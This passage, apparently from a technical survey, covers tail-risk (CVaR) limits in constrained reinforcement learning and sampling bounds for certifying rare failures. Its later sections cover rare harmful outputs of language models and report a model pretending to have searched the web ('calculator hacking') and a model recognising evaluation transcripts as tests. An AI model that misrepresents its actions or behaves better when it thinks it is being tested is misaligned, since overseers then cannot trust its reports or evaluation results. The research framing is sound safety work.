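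The second reason is that the critic predicts the tail from the current state, and the actor (the network that chooses actions) uses that prediction at every state. This is the fixed-α approach that makes plans inconsistent. In the earlier coin-toss example, the actor would learn to pay at state A, although gambling has the lower CVaR over whole runs.

Keswani and colleagues correct part of this. They use a quantile critic to guide the choice of actions, but they adjust the multiplier λ, which sets the overall strength of the penalty, using the CVaR of recent real episodes. A violation of the limit can therefore be detected even when the critic is wrong. But which actions the penalty discourages still depends on the critic's discounted, state-by-state tail. Their method has the lowest mean cost on seven of the ten benchmark tasks in their main results, but means don't show whether the tails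 were within the limit.

### Limiting each update, and a bound from the variance

Another line of work restricts how far each update may move the policy. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the relative entropy between the old and new action probabilities below a small number δ. Data from the old policy then still describe the new one fairly well, and the method can bound how far the new mean cost will exceed the limit. In the version that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gives, the bound is the largest expected cost advantage (how much more the new policy's action costs than the old policy's average in the same state) multiplied by

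√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this multiplier is about 1,400, which is too large for the bound to guarantee much. Without discounting, the bound is infinite. The bound also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

Others have built CVaR limits into such trust-region methods, most recently with a critic that predicts the whole cost distribution. The 2026 algorithm Canary, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces, avoids estimating the tail at all. It uses an inequality by Cantelli that bounds a probability by the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the total cost:

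P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²), for μ < d.

The right-hand side is at most α exactly when

μ + σ·√((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

The left-hand side of this condition is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have, so a policy that meets the condition meets both the CVaR limit and the probability limit. For the 90/10 policy this bound is 10 + 30 × 3 = 100, which equals the policy's CVaR because a cost with two values is the worst case. For most distributions the bound is well above the true CVaR. At α = 0.02 the budget has to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean.

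The variance is easier to estimate than the tail because every run with some cost contributes to it. Estimating it requires the average of C², which is not a sum of ordinary step costs. But if y is the cost so far, a step that costs c raises the square by (y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc, and the learner can use this increase as the step cost if the state includes y. A CVaR planner also needs y, but for a different purpose.

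The relative variance of the method's estimate depends on the share of runs with any cost, not on α. If only one run in a thousand has any cost, the method has no advantage over counting bad runs.

The Canary experiments limited the probability of exceeding the budget to 0.02 and trained each method 30 times on three tasks. The tasks involve a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a robot that drives to a goal among hazards, and an agent that crosses a small frozen lake with icy tiles. Each cell gives the share of training runs that met the limit on average over the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

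| Method | Battery | Hazards | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100%, 81 | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 0.67 |
| Trust region with a CVaR limit | 0%, 123 | 87%, 6.4 | 53%, 0.93 |
| CPO, counting runs over budget | 0%, 203 | 0%, 12.1 | 7%, 0.96 |
| No limit | 0%, 1,321 | 0%, 69.0 | 0%, 1.0 |

Canary met the limit most often, or tied for most often, on every task. But on the battery and hazard tasks it earned only about 6% as much reward as a policy without a limit. Every run on those two tasks also ended up violating the Cantelli condition that the algorithm was supposed to enforce. The runs that still met the probability limit did so because the condition is much stricter than the limit.

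### The remaining budget as part of the state

*Saute RL* (2022) adds to the state the fraction z of the cost budget that remains. This fraction starts at 1 and falls by c/d after a step that costs c, where d is the budget. Once z is negative, a penalty replaces the reward. The method seeks policies that almost surely stay within the budget. If each training episode instead starts with a random budget, a single policy can be learned for all of them, because the starting value of z identifies the budget.

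The method does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), tries to reduce them by adjusting the starting budget during training, using either a standard feedback controller or a second learning algorithm. More recent work extends the idea from almost-sure limits to risk measures. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 method that converts the problem of optimising optimized certainty equivalents, the class that includes CVaR and entropic risk, into ordinary expected-value learning on the larger state. As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the record lets the learner optimise the tail of the whole run, which avoids the mismatch between the critic's tail and the episode's.

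### Tests with a budget of 25

Tetteh and Fleming measured total cost over whole episodes of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the first section's budget of 25 and up to 1,000 steps per episode. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes with fresh layouts and no random exploration, then averaged the ten highest total costs. They call a policy tail-safe if that average is at most 25.

They began with five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost. Three combine an established learning method (PPO, TRPO or SAC) with a multiplier λ. The other two are CPO and FOCOPS, a simpler alternative to CPO. Only one task, PointGoal1, has results for all five.

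| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Reward | Mean cost | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

On two harder navigation tasks, the total cost of the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 246 and 455, with rewards of at most 11.1. Across all three tasks, this tail average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The preprint's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, fits only the CPO row of this table, because only CPO met the mean budget. CPO earned about a ninth of the best reward. The other methods exceeded the mean budget too, so most of these results show that training for a mean limit often fails to meet it, rather than that a policy can meet the limit and still have a high tail cost. Each figure comes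 from only one to four training runs.

Next, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter limit on the crowded navigation tasks, in 38 training runs:

- Feasibility gating maximises reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the robot can avoid violations, and minimises predicted violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state follows *Saute RL*.
- A tail-driven multiplier rises and falls with the worst of the last ten training episodes, or with a substitute computed from their mean and spread.
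- A quantile critic penalises the predicted tail of each action.

None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies in the final comparison was tail-safe, and one of them had no limit. As the penalty grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where the robot has to reach the right button, Tetteh and Fleming tried only the last two kinds. The reward stayed near zero, and the cost in the worst tenth averaged 200 to 420.

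Surprisingly, a robot can earn no reward and still enter the hazards. One policy, trained with only two hazards on the floor, had an average reward of −0.4 and kept 94 of its 100 episodes within budget. The other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 for the worst ten to reach the reported average of 116. This suggests that the robot sometimes stops or wanders in a hazard, and that training failed to find even a safe policy that earns no reward. It is not evidence that no safe policy exists.

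### Why running was easier than steering

Tetteh and Fleming also built their own method, OQ-SAC, and compared it with the multiplier version of SAC on four running tasks and four navigation tasks. In the running tasks, a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold. OQ-SAC penalises the average of the worst quarter of the quantiles its critics predict. While collecting data, it also shifts its actions towards those that look promising under optimistic estimates from its critics. The figures below are averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

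| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst tenth | SAC with multiplier: reward | SAC with multiplier: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper (running) | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
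| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four running tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, one of five runs was not tail-safe, with a worst tenth of 28.3. OQ-SAC was not tail-safe on any of the navigation tasks, and on three of them its tail was worse than that of the method that limits only the mean.

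The successes do not depend on the tail penalty. Tetteh and Fleming trained a version of OQ-SAC that penalises the mean of all the predicted quantiles instead of the tail, and it was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks they tried. On Hopper it earned 1,246, against 877 for the full method. A version with the tail penalty but without the optimistic exploration was also tail-safe on both tasks. They did not remove both features at once. All the versions used a fixed penalty weight chosen for each task, and that choice may have contributed to their success.

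Setting a stricter limit on the mean also worked on some tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC with a mean limit of 10 or 5, rather than the actual budget of 25, they found tail-safe policies on the same two tasks. On HalfCheetah the best of these earned a reward of 1,693, against 2,868 for OQ-SAC. With PPO they found a tail-safe policy only on Hopper. These results came from single training runs. WCSAC, which uses a normal approximation, was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its reward on Ant was negative. On Hopper, the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 180.

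Their explanation is that training controls the tail when the robot can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding nearly every time. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within budget, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The kind of cost probably matters too. A running robot can measure its own speed and stay a little below the threshold without losing much reward, whereas the robot on PointGoal1 has to find its way around obstacles in a layout it has never seen.

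The explanation describes the results more than it predicts them, since the share of safe, rewarding episodes is known only after training. The tail was controlled on every running task and on no navigation task, so we can't separate the effect of how often safe episodes occur from the other differences between the two kinds of task. Tetteh and Fleming tried to isolate it by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen hazards, that cost reached 397. The tail exceeded the budget even with one hazard, so the experiment didn't find a point at which control becomes possible. Each setting also had only one training run.

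### How often does a safe mean hide an unsafe tail?

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs for each combination. Of the 175 final policies, 18, or about one in ten, met the budget on average but not in the tail. Most combinations of method and task produced no such policy. The count may understate the problem, because it excludes policies that missed the mean budget, and several methods missed it by a wide margin.

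Hou and colleagues' setup differs from Tetteh and Fleming's in ways that matter for the tail. They replaced the benchmark's own costs with an artificial one, a small cost for every action plus a spike when the robot's sensor readings become large. They limit the average cost per step over an episode rather than the total cost. They tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so their worst 5% is the single costliest episode.

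Penalising the tail looked more useful in Hou and colleagues' tests than in Tetteh and Fleming's. On the first navigation task, PPO with a mean-cost multiplier had an average cost rate of 1.46 and a worst-episode rate of 2.01. A version that gives extra weight to the costliest runs had rates of 0.02 and 0.05, and earned almost the same reward, 17.1 against 18.8. This is weaker evidence for the tail-weighted version than it seems, because the two versions came from different code and Hou and colleagues did not tune the methods equally.

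Hou and colleagues' own method, BCPPO, trains five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalises actions on which their estimates differ. When they deleted part of the data, the estimates differed more in the missing region, so the disagreement does indicate where data is scarce. But the penalty will be small for a random hazard that appears often in the data, because the critics will give similar estimates of its average cost. The penalty is also zero whenever the mean-cost multiplier is zero, which was the case in 99.9% of the logged updates on one task. No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task, but Hou and colleagues say that the penalty provides no safety guarantee.

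### Which tail does a language model's training limit?

Developers of language models use closely related training methods. The model writes a response to a prompt, a second model scores it, and a policy gradient makes well-scored responses more likely. The usual objective is again the average score. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) applies CVaR to this setting to make toxic text rarer. An episode is one prompt with the model's continuation, and training concentrates on the worst-scoring episodes in each batch, so the tail covers prompts and outputs together.

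The CVaR depends on which distribution the tail is taken from. Suppose a tenth of prompts lead to a harmful response with probability 0.2, the rest never do, and a harmful response costs 1. At α = 0.05, the CVaR over prompts and responses together is (0.1 × 0.2)/0.05 = 0.4. Averaging over the responses to each prompt and then taking the worst 5% of prompts gives 0.2. Taking the worst 5% of responses to one of the risky prompts gives 1. The model would meet a limit of 0.5 under the first two definitions but not the third.

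The difference grows when the model acts as an agent and produces many outputs in one task. If each of 50 outputs is harmful with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.02 over single outputs. Over whole tasks, the CVaR of the number of harmful outputs is 1, because a task has 0.05 harmful outputs on average and all of them fall within the worst 5% of tasks. A model trained to limit the tail cost of single outputs can therefore still cause harm in nearly 5% of tasks.

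## How many trajectories does it take to certify a tail?

A tester can put a guaranteed upper limit on the tail of a system's total cost without a model of the system. The tester runs the finished policy many times, records the total cost of each run, and calculates the worst tail that is still plausible given those costs. The calculation uses only the costs, so the policy can be a neural network or a simple rule. For the robot with a budget of 25 unsafe steps and at most 1,000 per episode, it takes about 1,200 runs without a single unsafe step to certify, at 95% confidence, that the average of the worst tenth of episodes is within budget. Certifying the same for the worst hundredth takes about 12,000 such runs.

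### From a sample to a guarantee

The usual estimate of CVaR, which Tetteh and Fleming used, is the average of the αN highest costs among N independent runs. On average, it is at or below the true CVaR, because applying Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to a sample fits the threshold η to that sample. A guarantee therefore has to add a margin for sampling error to this estimate.

A bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), which *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) generalises, starts from the whole distribution of costs. Let U be the largest total cost that a run can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of runs that cost more than x exceeds the share in the sample by at most

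ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

for every x at once. In the worst distribution that fits this condition, an extra share ε of the runs costs U. If M is the average cost of the worst fraction α − ε of the sample, then

CVaR_α(C) ≤ [ε·U + (α − ε)·M]/α.

If ε is at least α, the bound is U. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, ε is 0.122, so the bound for the worst tenth is 1,000 even if every run has zero cost.

Brown's bound of 2007 adds an allowance to the estimate instead:

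CVaR_α(C) ≤ estimate + U·√(5·ln(3/δ)/(αN)).

The argument is simpler for a clean sample, in which every run costs nothing. If a run has a nonzero cost with probability p, and that cost is at most U, then the CVaR is at most pU/α. The probability of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. The tester can therefore rule out larger values of p, and needs about 3U/(αd) clean runs to certify that the CVaR is at most d. No valid method can certify this with fewer clean runs. For example, at α = 0.1, a policy that costs 1,000 with a probability just above 0.0025 breaks the limit but still has an 8% chance of producing 1,000 clean runs.

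The table gives the number of clean runs each method needs to certify, with 95% confidence, a CVaR of at most 25 when U = 1,000.

| Tail mass α | Direct argument | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 330,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 660,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 3.3 million | 24 million |

The first two columns of runs grow in proportion to 1/α and the last in proportion to 1/α². The general bounds require far more runs because their allowance assumes that costs may vary over the whole range up to U. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound in which the CVaR essentially replaces that range under the square root. For a CVaR of 25 and a range of 1,000, this makes the square-root term about six times smaller, a reduction that would otherwise take about 40 times as many runs.

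A tester who expects some costs can also fix a threshold η before the test and then bound an average. With η = 10 and α = 0.1, the limit holds if the average excess over 10 is at most 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If the sample average is half that, about 13,000 runs are enough to certify the limit with a standard Chernoff bound. At α = 0.01 it takes about 130,000.

### Why the largest possible cost must be known

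All these figures depend on U. Suppose 100 runs all have zero cost, but the system fails with probability 0.01, at a cost of one million. At α = 0.1 the true CVaR is at least 0.01 × 1,000,000/0.1 = 100,000. The chance that 100 runs miss the failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the failure cost a billion, the CVaR would be at least 100 million, but the 100 zero-cost runs would be the same. No calculation on those runs alone can therefore give a finite upper bound on the CVaR.

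A quantile, however, can be bounded without restricting the tail. If a tester makes 29 runs, the largest cost is at or above the VaR at α = 0.1 with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 29 fall below it is at most 0.9^29, or 4.7%. At α = 0.01 this takes 299 runs. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) also bounds the VaR without restricting the tail, but assumes a light tail to bound the CVaR. In the example, the VaR at α = 0.1 is 0, so the test's bound is correct even if no run costs a million.

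*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) covers heavy-tailed losses by assuming a known limit on some moment of the loss, such as its average square. The million-cost failure contributes 10 billion to the average square, so any limit below that would rule the failure out. We can't get that limit from the 100 clean runs either. For the robot, U comes from the design, since an episode has 1,000 steps and each costs at most 1.

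### The 30,000-run rule

Often the tester only wants to know how frequently something goes badly wrong. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in N runs is again (1 − p)^N, so ruling out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 29,956 runs. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and two raise it to about 63,000. If each run takes a robot ten minutes, 30,000 runs take 208 days.

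To have a good chance of passing the test, a system needs a true failure rate well below the one being certified. A system that fails once in 30,000 runs on average has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The same limit applies to large tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI tests a new language model by having it write the next reply in an older model's past conversations. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%, and ruling out such a rate would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

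### Making failures more common

Most test runs contain no failure, so the tester learns little from them about how failures happen. With importance sampling, which Tamar and colleagues used in training, the tester alters the system so that failures become common. If a run τ has probability P(τ) in the real system and Q(τ) in the altered one, the tester multiplies its result by the weight P(τ)/Q(τ) to correct for the change. Suppose the real failure rate is 0.0001, the altered system fails in a tenth of its runs, and each failure has a weight of 0.001. The tester then needs about 900 runs to get a standard error of 10% of the failure rate, compared with about a million in ordinary testing.

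The tester has to know the weights. If only the policy changes, the system's transition probabilities cancel out and the weight is a product of ratios of action probabilities, one for each step. This product varies widely over long runs. If each ratio is about 10% above or below 1, then after 1,000 steps one standard deviation of the log-weight corresponds to a factor of about 24 in the weight, so a few runs dominate the estimate. The altered system must also reach every kind of failure, because if it hardly ever produces one of them, the estimate will usually be too low but look precise.

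For a language model, the weights are easy to compute because the model gives a probability for each piece of text it generates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of a model by adding to its internal activations a vector that separates harmful from harmless answers. To keep the weights moderate, they blend the unsafe version with the original and switch back to the original partway through an answer. Across five models and 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples per request from the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

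Testing a model once per request can miss many failures that ordinary sampling finds. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its single most likely output, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they drew 10,000 samples per request.

The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, so there is no direct check on the lowest estimates, which go as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a model available only through an online service.

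### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme value theory uses moderately bad runs to estimate how bad the very worst ones are. Above a high enough threshold u, the excess Y = C − u of many distributions approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. If ξ is below 1 and α is below P(C > u), the fitted curve gives

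CVaR_α(C) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], with s = P(C > u)/α.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs cost more than u = 100 and that σ = 20. At α = 0.001 the ordinary estimate would use only one run. The formula uses all 50 and gives a CVaR of about 273 if ξ = 0.2. But it gives 198 if ξ = 0 and about 450 if ξ = 0.4, and 50 excesses are too few to tell which is right, since the usual standard error of ξ is then about 0.17. A lower threshold provides more data, but the theory fits less well there.

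Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use this formula to train neural networks. Their networks trade a stock each day to offset the cost of an option that the trader has sold, and the total cost is the loss left at the end. One network minimised the ordinary estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001, and another minimised the fitted estimate. On 100,000 fresh simulated runs the two performed almost identically, with largest losses of 50.1 for the ordinary estimate and 48.8 for the fitted one. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested both on 3,000 runs drawn only from the worst 0.1% of market outcomes. The network trained on the ordinary estimate lost 17.5 on average and 114 at most, compared with 10.0 and 84 for the network trained on the fitted estimate. They warn that the improvement on this second test doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

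The conditions favoured extrapolation, because the large losses came from sudden jumps in the share price, which occur in about one simulated run in 40. Even the smallest training set, with 50,000 runs, contained more than a thousand runs with a jump, so the curve only had to extend a pattern already in the data. But a curve fitted to a robot's near misses provides no information about a battery fire that has never happened. A statistical test of the fit won't reveal the problem, because the runs that would contradict the curve are missing. In the million-cost example, 100 clean runs contain no excesses to fit.

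### Bounds without a model of the costs

Conformal methods work for any cost distribution, provided that the next run is interchangeable with the test runs. Among 99 test runs and the next one, each is equally likely to have the highest cost, so the chance that the next run costs more than all 99 is at most 1%. This bound holds on average over the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have drawn, and the chance is higher for an unlucky set. The bound also doesn't limit how much more the next run might cost.

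Conformal risk control extends the idea to the average of a loss. The tester chooses a setting, such as how early a safety mechanism overrides a neural network's actions. Suppose that no loss exceeds B, that a more cautious setting never raises the loss, and that the most cautious one, such as switching the robot off, is sure to meet the target. The tester then picks the least cautious setting at which, as at every more cautious one,

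(sum of the N test losses + B)/(N + 1) ≤ target.

The added B accounts for the unseen loss on a future run. For a CVaR limit, the loss is the excess over a threshold η fixed in advance, and the target is α(d − η). With η = 0 and α = 0.1, the robot's target is 2.5 and B is 1,000, so 399 clean runs are enough. That is about a third of the earlier 1,200, because the guarantee holds on average over test samples, with no stated confidence for the particular sample collected.

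The condition that more caution never raises the loss can fail for trained controllers. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, stronger penalties often raised the tail cost. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) removes this condition, but the allowance for error then has a leading term of B·√(log(2m)/(2N)) when the tester compares m settings. With 20 settings, the robot needs about 295,000 runs to bring this term alone down to 2.5. A refinement replaces B in the leading term with the largest standard deviation, which helps when most losses are close to zero.

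Chen and colleagues (2025) apply conformal control to the tail of language-model harm. A developer uses human-rated answers to set the score at which an automatic judge rejects an answer, so that a tail measure of human-rated harm stays below a target. The guarantee covers only requests like those in the rated sample.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may answer billions of requests, but developers test only a tiny fraction of that number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of many requests from a small test. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model responds in the unwanted way. This probability is informative even when no answer in the test is bad.

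They then convert each probability p into a score −log(−log p) and assume, based on extreme value theory, that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer requests. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points shrinks the exponent by a third for each tenfold increase in requests, so it forecasts a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been about 0.03%, a fiftieth as much.

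Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. In a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05.

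These forecasts have no stated confidence level, so they are weaker than a certificate. Jones and colleagues always drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and the simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests but couldn't check this.

To save computation, most of Jones and colleagues' experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, although a model can phrase the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead use their importance-sampling method to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They reworded each of 309 requests 25 times and used 30% of the results to predict the worst of the rest, with good agreement. This is an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the remainder was only about twice as large as the sample, and a random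 split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts. Rewording matters a great deal. For one request to the model Phi-4, it raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model shows rare behaviour, without access to its weights. They draw 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% with the most severe responses. They then make small changes to those prompts to generate new ones, rejecting any whose responses fall below the severity threshold reached so far. Each round reaches responses about ten times rarer than the last. If 30% of the prompts reach the target severity after two rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. With 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort produces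 at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) for about 1 random prompt in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the figure was about 1 in 76.

The prompts are short strings of tokens generated with the help of a smaller model's vocabulary, so they don't resemble ordinary use. Replacing the smaller model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of getting stuck in repetition was 5% with one smaller model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a common yardstick for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases and make no claim of accuracy for much rarer events.

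### When a valid bound stops applying

Every bound above assumes that the tester fixed the policy before collecting the runs. Suppose that a developer has 50 candidate policies, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and wants to certify a rate below 1%. A policy passes if it completes 300 runs without a failure, which happens 5% of the time. The chance that at least one policy passes is 92%, and the developer would then release it with a false certificate. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, each policy needs a test with an error of 0.1%, or about 690 runs without a failure.

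Training compares far more than 50 policies, so this correction is rarely practical. The simplest solution is to train and select on one set of runs and certify on a fresh one. But the problem returns if the policy fails the test and the developer adjusts it and tests it again on the same runs, or if the tester chooses the threshold η after looking at the costs. Bounds that hold for all policies in a class at once, such as those in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoid the second set of runs but require a larger first set. The single-transition samples that Chávez and Li use can also be used to evaluate many policies, but the number needed grows with the number of states and actions, unlike the number of whole runs needed to certify one policy.

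A change in conditions after the test is harder to fix. Suppose the share of runs above any cost may rise by up to κ once the system is in use. The tester then has to replace ε with ε + κ in Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) develops this approach in general. For the robot at α = 0.1, a κ of 0.01 can add as much as 0.01 × 1,000/0.1 = 100 to the bound, which is four times the budget, and more test runs don't reduce this amount. The same calculation applies when the tests are run in a simulator that differs slightly from the real floor.

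OpenAI's simulated deployments suggest how large such differences are. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates after release. Across three releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2. Two cases in 100,000 conversations would give a 95% upper limit of about 6 per 100,000, so an ordinary confidence bound would not have covered the actual rate. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

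A policy can also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it labelled 99–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its runs in such evaluations have a different cost distribution from real use, and a bound computed from them doesn't apply to real use. The simulated deployments looked much more like real use, and OpenAI now remeasures misbehaviour rates after release with the same automatic graders.

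## Does a proven tail limit rule out catastrophes?

A proven limit CVaR_α(C) ≤ d restricts how often a catastrophe can happen, but it seldom rules one out. Suppose the cost function for the robot with a budget of 25 unsafe steps also assigns a cost of one million to starting a fire in an occupied building. With α = 0.1, a policy can meet the CVaR limit and still start 2.5 fires per million runs on average. Even that figure holds only if the cost function gives every catastrophe a high cost and the model gives it roughly the right probability.

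### How much probability a CVaR limit leaves

A CVaR of at most d implies P(C > d) ≤ α, and the probability of a cost much larger than d must be much smaller than α.

For a cost M far above d, let p be the probability that C reaches M. If p were α or more, the CVaR would be at least M, so p is below α and all these runs belong to the worst fraction α. They contribute at least pM to the total of that fraction, and the remaining runs in it contribute at least zero, because costs are never negative. The CVaR is then at least pM/α, and it can stay within d only if

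P(C ≥ M) ≤ αd/M.

The table compares this with other limits for d = 25, α = 0.1 and M = one million.

| Limit | Highest possible probability of a fire | Expected fires in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Mean at most 25 | 0.000025 | 25 |
| CVaR at most 25 | 0.0000025 | 2.5 |
| Mean at most 2.5 | 0.0000025 | 2.5 |
| Entropic risk at most 25, β = 0.1 | Below 1 in 10^43,000 | Effectively none |

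Nobody knows a real probability to 43,000 decimal places, so in practice a policy meets the entropic limit only if the model sets the probability of a fire to exactly zero.

A CVaR limit alone gives no better bound, because a policy that starts a fire with probability 0.0000025 and otherwise costs nothing has a CVaR of (0.0000025 × 1,000,000)/0.1 = 25, exactly the budget. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make three runs a day completes a million runs in about eleven months. If the fires are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is 92%. If one software fault can affect every robot on the same day, the expected number of fires is still at most 2.5, but they come in clusters.

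A limit on the mean gives the same protection if it is ten times as strict. CVaR reweights the probability of each run by a factor of at most 1/α, so with non-negative costs CVaR_α(C) is at most E[C]/α. A mean of at most αd = 2.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25, and Markov's inequality gives the same bound of 2.5 fires per million runs. A planner who cares only about fires can use this mean limit and ignore the threshold η and the running total.

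The CVaR limit is still worth its extra computation because it allows routine costs. Suppose the robot can deliver 20 packages per run by spending 20 steps in hazards on every run, or 12 packages by spending 2. Both policies meet a CVaR limit of 25, but only the slower one meets a mean limit of 2.5.

Routine costs and catastrophes draw on the same budget, however. If every run costs at least c, the argument above gives

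P(C ≥ M) ≤ α(d − c)/(M − c).

The faster policy, with c = 20, can therefore start at most 0.5 fires per million runs. If an engineer finds a way to deliver as many packages without entering the hazards, the limit allows five times as many fires.

For a given M, the bound depends only on the product αd, which has to be 0.001 to hold fires to one in a billion runs. With α = 0.1, the budget d would be 0.01, which forbids almost all routine contact with hazards. With α = 0.00004, the budget can stay at 25. Certifying either limit from data takes three billion clean runs, by the rule of 3U/(αd) with U now one million.

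### An investor under a quantile limit

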